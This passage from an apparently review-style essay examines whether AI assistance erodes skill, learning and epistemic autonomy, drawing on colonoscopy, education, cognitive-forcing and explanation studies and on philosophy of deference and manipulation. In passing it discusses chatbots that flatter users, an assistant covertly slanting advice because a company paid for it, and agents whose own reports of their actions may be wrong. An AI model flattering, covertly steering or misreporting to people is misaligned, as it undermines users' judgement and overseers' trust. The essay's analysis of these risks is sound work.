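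Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may also differ because people pay less attention while AI is part of their routine and recover once it is gone. The Polish endoscopists were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Mori, who worked on both studies, is well placed to compare them.

However, a Japanese study does not fit this explanation well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) examined a hospital that had put AI in half of its examination rooms, so its endoscopists also worked both with and without AI over the same period. Across 4,712 examinations in three years, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and endoscopists who had started with high detection rates improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls the result reassuring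 but notes that it comes from a single hospital and that the team included developers of the AI system.

Together, the colonoscopy studies make a large and lasting loss of skill unlikely in experienced endoscopists, at least over the periods studied. They do not rule out a smaller or temporary drop in attention.

### Failing to learn

People who are still learning may be at greater risk, because they can miss the practice that builds the skill. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse in the exam that followed, when nobody had AI. Students whose chatbot gave teacher-prepared hints instead of answers did about as well in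 the exam as those who had never had AI.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar result among working programmers. Fifty-two programmers worked on tasks with a software library that was new to them, and a random half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz immediately afterwards, without AI, those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The trial was small and lasted a single session, so it can't show whether the programmers would have caught up with a few weeks of practice.

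Both trials show that people can learn less from a task when they finish it with AI than when they finish it without. Neither shows that people lose skills they already have, which is a different problem with a different remedy. AI assistance doesn't have to reduce learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small retrospective study of six endoscopists, linked training with an AI detector to better independent work later. A detector that marks a polyp shows the trainee what to look for, but a chatbot that solves the equation can leave the student with nothing to do.

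An even more famous study provides less evidence about skill than the headlines suggested. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people with electrodes on the scalp (EEG) while they wrote short essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. Those using ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely different parts of the brain coordinate their activity, and many could not quote from the essay they had just written.

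That is good evidence that they were less engaged with their essays, but not that their brains were damaged, because a brain with less to do will be less active. To see what happened without AI, the researchers asked people back for a fourth session and swapped the tools, but only 18 came. Those who had been using ChatGPT still showed weaker connectivity when they wrote unaided than people who had written unaided all along, but this was their first unaided session, and the others had already practiced for three. The study did not test whether anyone had become a worse writer.

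### Lost skill or changed habits?

A fall in unaided performance could mean that a person has lost a skill or has stopped using it. Osmani doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might instead have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when an AI was marking polyps. Endoscopists who are used to waiting for a marker may keep searching less widely without the AI, even though they still know how to search.

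To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could remind endoscopists before an examination that they will be working without AI, and give them a reason to be especially thorough. If their detection rate recovered at once, the problem would be habit. If it recovered over several weeks, they would have been out of practice. Researchers could reasonably say the endoscopists had lost the skill only if the rate stayed low. None of the colonoscopy studies did this, and the Polish study had no record of how long endoscopists spent looking.

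Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter on *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, describe a change of habit that could be an improvement, which they call skill reallocation. An endoscopist who can rely on an AI to spot polyps might spend less effort scanning each image and more on moving the camera into hard-to-see parts of the bowel. The AI can't mark a polyp that never appears on the screen, so patients could benefit even if the endoscopist became slightly worse at spotting polyps unaided. Nobody has yet shown that endoscopists shift their effort this way.

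Van de Sande and colleagues argue that reallocation becomes unsafe when a hospital does not preserve the skills people need if the AI fails or misleads them. They recommend that hospitals measure performance separately with and without AI, and schedule regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. This practice takes time, which would be wasted on skills nobody will need again. Ruth, an accountant, has probably become slower at adding up columns of figures since she started using spreadsheets, and she has no reason to practise. But she still needs to notice when a spreadsheet gives a total ten times too large, and she can't rely on the spreadsheet to do that for her.

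## Which forms of AI assistance keep people thinking?

Suppose Ruth takes the hospital job and asks an assistant which of the two pension schemes she should join. If it names one and explains why, she only has to judge the explanation. If it makes her pick a scheme before it reveals its own choice, she has to work out an answer herself. It could also ask her how long she expects to stay, or argue against the scheme she prefers, and leave the decision to her. Or it could enrol her and send a summary, which she only has to read.

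### Explanations

Researchers hoped that explanations would help people catch an AI's mistakes, because people should doubt a recommendation whose reasons make no sense. Early experiments looked encouraging because people who saw recommendations with explanations did better than people working alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in the experiments they reviewed would have done better alone than with the person. Participants could therefore score well just by agreeing with the AI, so an explanation that made them agree more often would look like a success.

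Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law-school admission test. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's answer. For the logic questions, a researcher wrote an explanation of a sentence or two with the help of a test-preparation book.

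On the beer reviews, people got 82% right alone, the AI got 84%, and people who saw its answer and confidence got 89%. Those who also saw an explanation got 88%, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the answer was right and lower it when the answer was wrong. Even highlights that a researcher had chosen by hand did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews, so poor explanations were not the whole problem.

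The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw its explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most of these mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people became less impressed by the AI's explanations after seeing it fail on obvious cases.

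Language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave a short explanation with every answer, and people who consulted it still followed most of its wrong ones. In Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment, seeing an AI's reasoning made people defer to it more, even though it knew less than they did. This suggests that such explanations can make the problem worse. But participants in Landes and colleagues' experiment seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications.

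These results fit together if an explanation helps people catch a mistake only when they can easily see what is wrong with the explanation. If the assistant recommends a pension scheme to Ruth, who is 34, because she is about to retire, she will notice the error. If it overstates how much the hospital contributes, she won't notice unless she reads the scheme rules, and the explanation may make reading them seem unnecessary. Sánchez's idea about mammograms, that AI helps most when its output is quick to check, would then apply to explanations too.

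### Making people think before they see the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is. They borrowed a technique from medicine called cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgments. For example, a hospital might use a checklist or have doctors pause before settling on a diagnosis.

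The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something lower in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the three cognitive forcing designs, people had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

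| | Without AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Also found the best replacement when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Cognitive forcing reduced by a quarter the share of wrong AI suggestions that people followed, but people without AI still did far better on the questions where the AI was wrong. The three forcing designs (waiting, clicking and answering first) did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

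Forcing also made almost no difference to accuracy over all the questions. The percentages imply that people in the forcing designs found the right ingredient about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with about 72% for people who saw its suggestion at once. If the AI is right on a share p of the questions, and people behave as they did here, forcing improves accuracy when:

67p + 27(1 − p) > 72p + 8(1 − p)

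This holds when p is below about 0.79. The threshold is rough because it is calculated from rounded averages and a small difference that could be due to chance. But it shows why designers have more reason to force people to think when the AI is often wrong than when it is nearly always right.

Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort, and concluded that forcing helped high scorers more. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of high scorers who got the whole answer right from 2% to 11%. Among low scorers, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But both groups got much better at finding the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% for high scorers and from 9% to 26% for low scorers), so the evidence that forcing widens the gap between them is fairly weak.

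Some later chatbot experiments used similar designs. In one, by Hussein Keke and colleagues, people did better when they could answer before consulting ChatGPT. But ChatGPT's answers were always right, so the study can't show whether answering first helps people catch errors.

Making people ask for advice seems to be a weak safeguard, because it does little to stop those who already want the answer. When participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' study had to request the AI's answers, they did so for most of the film questions. Shaw and Nave's participants had to open the chat themselves, and they usually accepted what it told them.

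### Assistants that ask questions

An assistant can also decline to give an answer instead of delaying it. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (Gousopoulos, 2026) tested such an assistant with 270 secondary-school students who were deciding how a community should respond to climate change. Ninety students investigated the problem with an AI that asked for evidence, raised objections and pointed out people they had overlooked, but would not make the decision. Another 90 did the same investigation with printed questions and help from a teacher. The last 90 had ordinary lessons on the same material.

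Before and after the lessons, students worked through a decision on paper, and raters scored seven steps, from defining the problem to monitoring the results. The total could range from 7 to 28.

| Group | Before | After | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation with the questioning AI | 12.3 | 18.3 | 6.0 |
| Investigation without AI | 12.7 | 17.3 | 4.6 |
| Ordinary lessons | 12.3 | 14.9 | 2.6 |

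More of the improvement over ordinary lessons came from the investigation than from the AI. The AI added the most to monitoring the results and planning how to carry out the decision, and little to defining the problem and comparing options. Gousopoulos suggests that an AI can follow up on the weak points in a student's plan, which a printed question can't do.

The result warrants caution for several reasons. The researcher assigned whole classes to each group, so a few good teachers could account for some of the difference. The AI group also got a briefing on how to check an AI's claims. And of the 1,890 changes in score (270 students on seven steps), none was a decrease, which is surprising because students have bad days and raters are not perfectly consistent.

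Gousopoulos concludes that AI helps most when it questions rather than answers, but the experiment didn't test this because no group had an AI that gave answers. In the Turkish mathematics trial, which comes closer to testing it, students did worse in a later exam after practising with an ordinary chatbot, but not after practising with one that gave hints.

Students who checked the AI's claims more often improved more (a correlation of 0.52), but so did students who sent it more messages (0.50). Both may just be signs of a hard-working student. Gousopoulos also reports that no student met the threshold for over-reliance, but does not say what the threshold was.

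### Assistants that argue the other side

If Ruth likes the first pension scheme, an assistant could make the best case for the second. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes building this kind of "devil's advocate" into AI systems. It also proposes showing people where several AI agents disagree instead of merging their views into one answer. The proposals draw on research on human groups, in which a persistent dissenting minority leads other members to consider more alternatives. The paper does not test them in an experiment on people.

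Bansal and colleagues had already tried a modest version of this. In one design, when the AI's confidence about a review was low, it highlighted the evidence for both its own answer and the opposite one. People became less likely to agree with the AI in these cases, as the researchers intended. But doubting an answer only helps if the person can then tell whether it is wrong, and accuracy did not significantly improve.

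A dissenting assistant will sometimes argue against a correct answer. An AI that is right 84% of the time, like the one that judged the reviews, gives about five right answers for every wrong one. If the dissenting assistant talks people out of one right answer in 20, it must also talk them out of more than a quarter of the wrong ones to keep overall accuracy from falling.

A devil's advocate may also persuade people without making them think. Krügel and colleagues' participants tended to side with whichever argument about the trolley problem they read, and a devil's advocate also argues for only one side. Showing people the arguments for both sides together would reduce this risk. An experimenter could also compare how people respond to strong and weak counterarguments, because someone who is weighing them should resist the weak ones.

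### Suggestions, verdicts and drafts

The same person may think hard about one kind of AI output and accept another with little thought. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 university students to look for failures in a shopping chatbot, such as invented product claims or unsafe recommendations. Each student spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes working with three AI tools. One tool suggested ways to test the chatbot, another judged whether the chatbot had failed, and the third drafted a report.

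Students tried a wider range of tests with the tools, and their average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. But the students themselves judged whether a test had succeeded in finding a failure, and those with the tools had usually seen the AI's verdict. Some of the increase may therefore come from a change in what they counted as a failure.

Of the 71 students, 21 ignored the suggested tests, 33 used only those, and 17 combined them with tests of their own. Many said the suggestions gave them ideas they wouldn't have had, but six said they began to think along the same lines as the AI.

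The students were less independent when judging and reporting. The AI flagged a failure in 275 of 310 tests, and students named the same type of failure in 96% of those cases. They submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports without changing a word. One student said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

Park and colleagues distinguish between giving people material to reason with, as the suggested tests did, and doing part of the reasoning for them, as the verdicts and drafts did. Their experiment supports this distinction only loosely, because everyone had all three tools at once, and people may put more effort into inventing tests than into filling in reports even without AI.

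It is also unclear whether agreeing with the AI was a mistake, because no independent expert judged the chatbot's replies. Students nearly always agreed with the AI about the type of failure, but they counted only 51 of the 310 tests as successful, so they seem to have used some judgment of their own about which flags mattered.

The distinction also depends on what people do with the output. Nearly half of the students used only the tests the AI suggested, so this "material" may have replaced the work of thinking up their own. A draft could be material to reason with if Ruth received two conflicting pension recommendations and had to combine them.

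### Reviewing what an agent has done

An agent can take over almost the whole decision, framing the question, picking the options and doing the search before the person starts to deliberate. Suppose Ruth asks an agent to sort out her pension. It compares the schemes, chooses one, fills in the form and sends her a summary. She can check that her name is right on the form and that the reasons sound sensible. But the summary may not mention that the agent assumed she would stay in her job until she retired, or that it never considered paying in extra.

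In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this leaves people badly placed to oversee agents. Having the agent ask permission at every step doesn't solve the problem, because people who have to approve many requests stop reading them closely (approval fatigue). Reviewing everything at the end is also hard, because an agent can produce more than anyone can read, and its own account of what it did may be wrong. The paper cites research on experienced programmers who trusted a coding agent's plan as a guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

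They suggest ways to give the person something to decide:

- The person records their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation.
- The agent stops before an important step and offers alternatives, rather than one action to approve or reject.
- The agent groups related actions so that the person can judge them together.
- The employer plants known errors in the agent's work and gives reviewers a break or more training when they miss them.

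Under the second of these, Ruth's agent would stop before submitting the form, show her both schemes and ask how long she expected to stay. That would take her a few minutes, and she would make the most important part of the decision herself. The hard part is choosing where to stop. If the agent also asked her to confirm her address, her tax code and other routine details, she might approve the pension scheme as automatically as the rest.

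Mitchell and colleagues go further and claim that overseeing an AI erodes the skills that oversight requires. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. The argument is plausible, but part of their evidence is the EEG study of essay writers, which did not test oversight skills. The larger colonoscopy studies did not find that experienced doctors lost their skill. The paper reports no experiment, so its remedies are still proposals.

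The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Its reply is that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, often across many steps. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

### Is the friction worth it?

Making people answer first, wait or respond to questions takes time, and people may avoid tools that require these steps. In the meal experiment, which took 15 minutes on average, a 30-second wait on each of 13 questions would add up to six and a half minutes. The people who waited did not get more answers right overall.

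The evidence that people dislike friction is weaker than it appears. Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off because participants who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. But this is a correlation, and we would expect people who trust an AI to follow more of its errors whatever the design. Average ratings differed much less between designs.

| Agreement on a five-point scale | Without AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
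|---|---|---|---|
| Would like to use the system often | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trusted the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| Found the task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |

The only statistically significant difference between the two kinds of AI assistance was in complexity. People clearly preferred an AI that made them think to no AI.

However, these participants were paid to finish and could not switch to a faster assistant. Gousopoulos's students spent the same amount of time in lessons whether or not an AI questioned them, but they couldn't leave the classroom either. Ordinary users are free to stop using an assistant or switch to another. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to a chatbot that took their side, so a company that made its assistant more demanding might lose customers to a competitor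 that didn't.

Friction isn't always good for people, even if they would put up with it. Ruth was better off not reading the scheme rules when her chatbot was right 80% of the time, so an assistant that made her read them would have wasted her evening. The case for friction is stronger when someone else would suffer from a mistake, or when people greatly overestimate how reliable the AI is.

A designer could also make people stop and think only when the AI is likely to be wrong. Bansal and colleagues' AI made eight mistakes on each set of 50 reviews, and seven of the eight were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. Interrupting people on only those 25 would have halved the interruptions, but left them with no prompt to question the eighth mistake, which the AI made with high confidence. This approach also depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, and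 the researchers had to correct their model's confidence scores before using them.

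## When does AI influence undermine a person's epistemic autonomy?

Epistemic autonomy, also called epistemic agency, is a person's control over how they form and revise their beliefs. Philosophers disagree about what it requires. Some believe that people have an interest in this control as well as in being right, so they could lose something by relying on an assistant that was always right, even though it would give them little practical reason to stop and think.

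Suppose Ruth and a new colleague, Amir, ask the same assistant which hospital pension scheme to join. One scheme guarantees an income in retirement, and the other invests the money. The assistant recommends the guaranteed scheme to both and gives a page of reasons. Ruth reads the page, checks the main reasons against the scheme rules, and agrees. Amir reads the first line and joins. Suppose the guaranteed scheme is better for both of them. They hold the same true belief and have made the same choice, so a measure of accuracy or reliance would not distinguish them.

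### Competence and conscientious belief

Kant urged people to use their own reason. Taken strictly, this advice would count against Ruth as well as Amir, because she started from the assistant's answer and trusted whoever wrote the scheme rules. Nobody could live by such a standard. Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, reject both an extreme and a weak version of this ideal, which they call epistemic egoism. They suggest that autonomy typically has four features, each of which comes in degrees:

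- working things out for oneself
- trusting others for good reasons
- forming beliefs without bypassing one's own cognitive competences
- believing conscientiously, which roughly means taking care to get things right.

Ruth does well on most of these. Amir worked out nothing and bypassed his own competence, but whether he trusted the assistant for good reasons depends on his history with it. He has some reason to trust it about pensions if he has checked a dozen of its answers about tax and found them all correct, but not if he just likes its confident tone.

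Bracker and van Woudenberg give the example of Grammarly, which suggests corrections to a person's writing. A nine-year-old who uses it has minimal autonomy, but a professional editor's autonomy remains high, presumably because she can recognise a bad correction. An auditor therefore can't rate an AI product's effect on autonomy without knowing who is using it.

However, a person can have low autonomy without the AI having lowered it. The younger Agnes might depend just as heavily on a teacher. To show that Grammarly undermined her autonomy, an auditor would have to compare her with a similar child who learned to write without it. The graded approach also does not specify how to weigh the four features when a person does well on one and badly on another.

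Bracker and van Woudenberg also describe "autonomy self-deception", in which people become dependent on the AI while wrongly believing they are still competent. Amir would be an example if he later explained the pension schemes to a colleague as though he had compared them himself.

### Skill and values within a domain

A person can be autonomous in one area of life and not in another. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, therefore examine autonomy within a domain, such as diagnosing patients or managing money. They divide it into skilled competence (the ability to make informed judgments in that domain) and authentic values (values that are truly the person's own). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also discusses autonomy in terms of competence and authenticity. It warns that biased or low-quality information from AI can threaten both, but also notes that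 AI can make complex topics more accessible.

Competence includes knowing when to doubt one's tools. A radiologist can see when a patient didn't hold their breath during an MRI scan, so she knows not to rely on the image. AI systems rarely give such signals when they fail. Buijsman and colleagues propose adding some, such as a warning when a case is unlike the system's training data. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how well this would work.

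Their example of NarxCare shows that a person can have competence and still find it hard to use. The system uses medication purchases to predict whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted, and it can count painkillers the patient bought for a pet. A doctor who asks about the purchases can discover the mistake. But doctors who prescribe more than the system advises may be labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licences. Checking the AI's reasons protects a person's autonomy only if they can act on what they find.

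Values are harder to protect because people may not notice them changing. Buijsman and colleagues suggest, as a basic condition, that a person must be able to become aware of a change in their values. Otherwise they can't judge whether the change fits with who they are. Most participants who wrote with Jakesch and colleagues' slanted assistant didn't notice the slant, so their change of opinion might not meet this condition.

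There is less evidence for lasting changes. Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people who classified medical images with a biased AI kept making the same kind of error after the researchers took it away. It measured errors on one later task, not values. The idea that small shifts accumulate over years is still a hypothesis.

By this account, Amir exercised no skill at choosing pensions, but that may not matter. Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer can reasonably give up some ability to code alone if she achieves more with an AI. They worry more about people losing control over their decisions and values. If the assistant's advice put security ahead of growth, Amir adopted that ranking without seeing it. Ruth had a better chance of noticing it, but she might have adopted it too while busy checking the facts.

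### Control over changing one's mind

In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, Coeckelbergh (2025) discusses people's control over forming and revising their beliefs. He adapts an example about Claire, who grew up in a racist environment believing that white people are superior. She learns that this has no scientific basis and wants to give up the belief. AI on social media could make that harder. A propagandist could use it to target her, or a personalised feed could leave out people who disagree. AI could also keep showing her statistics that link skin colour with success, which might seem to support her old belief even though they don't show what causes the link.

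Claire is still free to change her mind, but keeping the belief now takes less effort than giving it up. Claire's case is Coeckelbergh's thought experiment, and he is writing mainly about social media rather than chatbots.

The idea helps explain what Amir may have lost even though his belief is true. Suppose the hospital announces that the guaranteed scheme will pay a full pension only to people who stay for ten years. Ruth knows she chose the scheme for its predictable income, so she can see at once that the news matters. Amir doesn't know the reasons for his belief, so he may ignore the announcement. He could ask the assistant again, but then whether he revises his belief depends on the assistant.

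Amir might say that he exercised his autonomy when he chose to skip the page of reasons, because nobody forced him to. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) responds to this kind of argument by separating free choice from epistemic agency, since a person can freely choose to rely on AI while doing very little reasoning. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes how many such choices can add up to what it calls substitution. The user gradually stops forming her own reasons and consulting people who might disagree, even though she agrees to each small step.

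Still, people have to choose what to think about. If Amir skipped the pension reasons to spend the evening on a medical decision about his mother, he may have used his reasoning where it mattered most. One delegated decision is weak evidence that he has lost control of his beliefs.

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes in more testable terms what happens when people take beliefs from an AI. It sets three conditions: the AI's output helped cause the belief, the person reasons from the belief or acts on it, and the belief continues to guide them later. In the paper's example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. She keeps shopping there, and eventually she and others see her as posh, which she never wanted to be.

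These conditions help detect influence, but they don't distinguish Ruth's case from Amir's. The assistant helped cause each person's belief, and each acted on it and may still hold it next year. An auditor who used only these conditions would count careful learning from an AI as belief offloading.

### Helping people inquire

*The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) describes a dilemma. People face more complicated choices than they can handle alone, so they need AI's help to act effectively. But if an AI frames all their choices, it may end up setting their priorities. Koralus proposes that AI act like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the important questions but lets them reach their own answers.

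According to Koralus, people naturally aim for judgments that would, by their own standards, survive an appropriate range of further questions. He calls having such judgments erotetic equilibrium ("erotetic" means "concerning questions"). If a question helps someone reach it, any resulting change of mind is their own, whether they thought of the question themselves or an AI asked it.

Influence can also push people away from this state without giving them false information. Koralus imagines ordering dinner in a hurry. He would normally choose fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and he would stand by that choice if he thought about it. Then the delivery app shows him what is most popular in his area, and he orders that because he is afraid of missing out, even though popularity isn't what he cares about on reflection.

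Koralus says that a judgment can be in equilibrium even if the person has never considered the questions. Amir's pension choice would be in equilibrium if he would stick to it after someone asked how long he expected to stay and how much risk he could accept. Ruth's could fail this test, even though she checked the reasons on the page, if she would change her mind when someone raised a consideration that the page left out. How much a person reads is therefore only evidence about whether their judgment would survive questioning.

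It is difficult to decide which questions are appropriate. An assistant that asked Ruth how she would feel if the stock market crashed, but never mentioned inflation, could steer her with questions alone. Koralus recognises that questions can manipulate people, and he requires the AI to be seeking the truth. He suggests that communities of inquirers should work out which questions matter, but he accepts that nobody can settle this completely.

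### Persuasion and manipulation

A person who persuades rationally offers reasons that the other person can assess and reject, while a manipulator gets someone to believe or do something in a way that doesn't depend on whether the reasons are good. Buijsman and colleagues note that philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Susser and colleagues emphasise the manipulator's intentions, while Klenk emphasises carelessness.

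The disagreement over whether manipulation requires intent or only carelessness matters for AI because a chatbot may not have intentions. If manipulation requires intent, a chatbot that flatters its users manipulates them only if someone, such as its developer, meant it to. If carelessness is enough, the developer could be responsible for manipulation that nobody planned.

Suppose the assistant tells Amir that most of his colleagues chose the guaranteed scheme, and it says this only because the company that runs the scheme pays for the mention. The statement is true, and the scheme is right for him. But the company would have paid for the same message if the other scheme had been better, so Amir has reached the truth partly by luck. He also doesn't know about the payment, so he can't discount the advice as he would a salesman's. *Situating Vulnerability* calls this kind of hidden pressure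 "stealth influence" and points out that people don't defend themselves against influence they don't perceive.

Telling people about the influence may not solve the problem. People's attitudes shifted even when researchers warned them that a writing assistant was biased. Telling Amir that the company pays the assistant would give him a reason to be suspicious, but he would still not know how far to correct his judgment.

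Persuasion and manipulation are sometimes hard to tell apart. A page of true reasons can mislead by leaving things out, and Ruth can check only the reasons it includes. Some influence is also unavoidable. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends "nudges", which change people's behaviour without removing any options, partly by arguing that every choice has to be presented somehow. For example, a hospital must enrol staff in a pension by default, leave them out by default, or make them choose.

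Koralus replies that an accidental frame differs from one designed to move people in a particular direction. He adds that AI makes designed frames harder to challenge because it can show each person a different one. Employees who all saw the same slanted form could complain about it together, but they might never find out that an assistant had slanted its advice differently for each of them.

### Why deferring can be reasonable

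Much of the case against Amir would also apply to someone who takes a doctor's advice without reading the research behind it. Everyone depends on experts in this way. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends preemptionism, the view that when a person recognises someone as an authority on a question, the authority's belief should replace the person's own reasons, not just add to them.

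The main argument for deferring completely to an AI assistant is that it may have a better track record. Suppose the assistant is right on 90 of 100 two-choice pension questions and Amir is right on 70, and their errors are independent. They would disagree on about 34 questions, with the assistant right on 27 and Amir on 7. If Amir always followed the assistant, he would get 90 right. If he trusted himself on half of the disagreements, chosen at random, he would get only 80. Someone who cares about the truth therefore has a good reason to defer completely, even when their own reasoning leads to a different answer.

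But if Amir could pick out the seven questions that he got right and the assistant got wrong, he would score 97. Critics of preemptionism think people should keep their own reasons partly because people sometimes know things an authority has missed, as the participants in Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment did.

Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that AI makes the usual problems with preemptionism worse. People may assume that a system with an impressive record has already considered everything they know. They may have trouble recognising when it has misled them, because it doesn't hesitate or express doubt as a human expert might. And if it gives no reasons, preemptionism requires them to abandon their own without getting any in return.

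He proposes that people should normally defer to an AI that has proved reliable, but hold back in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the AI.
- There is evidence that it is biased or keeps making mistakes.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has a relevant reason that the AI probably didn't consider.

Lange presents this as a way of combining the AI's answer with one's own reasons. But when none of the four situations arises, his rule requires people to defer, as Zagzebski's does. Amir could follow it without reading the page if he had good evidence that the assistant was reliable and was alert to reasons for doubt. Lange thinks few current AI systems meet the requirements, which include sustained accuracy, continuing checks and a way for users to notice problems. He considers some narrow medical-imaging systems close.

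*Experts or Authorities?* argues that AI systems aren't experts because they lack understanding, although it allows that future systems might have a form of authority. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that language models produce convincing answers without forming, testing or revising beliefs. But people sensibly rely on thermometers, which have no beliefs either. An AI's lack of understanding matters more if its fluent answer makes Amir feel that he understands pensions when he doesn't.

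### How AI differs from a human expert

The case for deference depends on Amir being able to tell when the assistant is reliable. With a doctor, he can look for qualifications, ask for a second opinion and rely on a regulator to remove the worst doctors. With a general chatbot, a good record on tax may be weak evidence that it is reliable on pensions. Jones and colleagues found that people who got no feedback could not tell a helpful AI from one that was always wrong. Many people may therefore be deferring without the evidence that would justify it, though this doesn't make deference wrong in principle.

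Another difference is that many people use the same few models. Imagine that 1,000 hospital employees each ask a different adviser, and each adviser has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. About 100 employees will get bad advice, and some will discover it when they compare notes. If they all ask one model that gives everyone the same answer, there is a 90% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 10% chance that everybody does, in which case comparing notes won't reveal the error.

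Amir's own risk is 10% in both cases, so shared errors don't make his deference less rational. They harm the group by removing the disagreement that would help members correct mistakes. They also make one of Lange's safeguards less useful, because a second opinion from the same model is worth little. Real chatbots fall between these extremes, since their answers vary with what people ask and tell them.

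Deference is also harder to justify about values than about facts. Even if the assistant has an excellent record of predicting investment returns, nobody can check its record on how much Amir should care about security, because there are no agreed right answers. Its track record therefore gives him no reason to defer on that question. Facts and values are easy to confuse here, since "Which scheme is better?" sounds factual but depends on both.

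The distinction allows some advice about values. An AI might accurately predict that Amir would regret taking a risk, which is a factual claim he can use. Koralus adds that people partly discover what they value by making decisions. If Amir always lets the AI decide, he may have fewer chances to learn what he values.

### What daily users feel they gain

People who use AI every day often say it gives them more control over their lives. Beacock, Xu and colleagues studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, using video diaries of their AI use and interviews of about two hours in their homes and offices (*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, 2026). Participants most often reported a stronger sense of agency, which the researchers define as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world.

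Participants said that AI helped them complete tasks, think clearly, handle emotions, deal with other people and, less often, navigate institutions. These gains seemed to matter more to them than the AI's mistakes. One chatbot promised to make an investor presentation for a business owner, whom the researchers call Rhonda, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it, partly because she felt AI had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult.

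If Rhonda's account is right, AI helped her escape other people's control over her beliefs. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) suggests that AI could more generally defend people against some kinds of manipulation and help them notice their own biases. An account of epistemic autonomy that treats all AI influence as a threat would miss such cases.

But feeling able to act is different from having control over one's beliefs. Amir may feel more capable now that his pension is sorted out, even though he couldn't explain the choice. Some participants had similar worries. One man stopped himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum and feared he was "getting dumb". People who doubted their own abilities often deferred more to AI, and one woman kept revising her work emails because she assumed ChatGPT's versions were better than hers.

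Participants with unpredictable lives and little support tended to use AI for more sensitive matters and reported the largest gains. They may have benefited the most, but they may also have had fewer friends or relatives who could tell them that the AI was wrong, and the interviews can't distinguish between these explanations.

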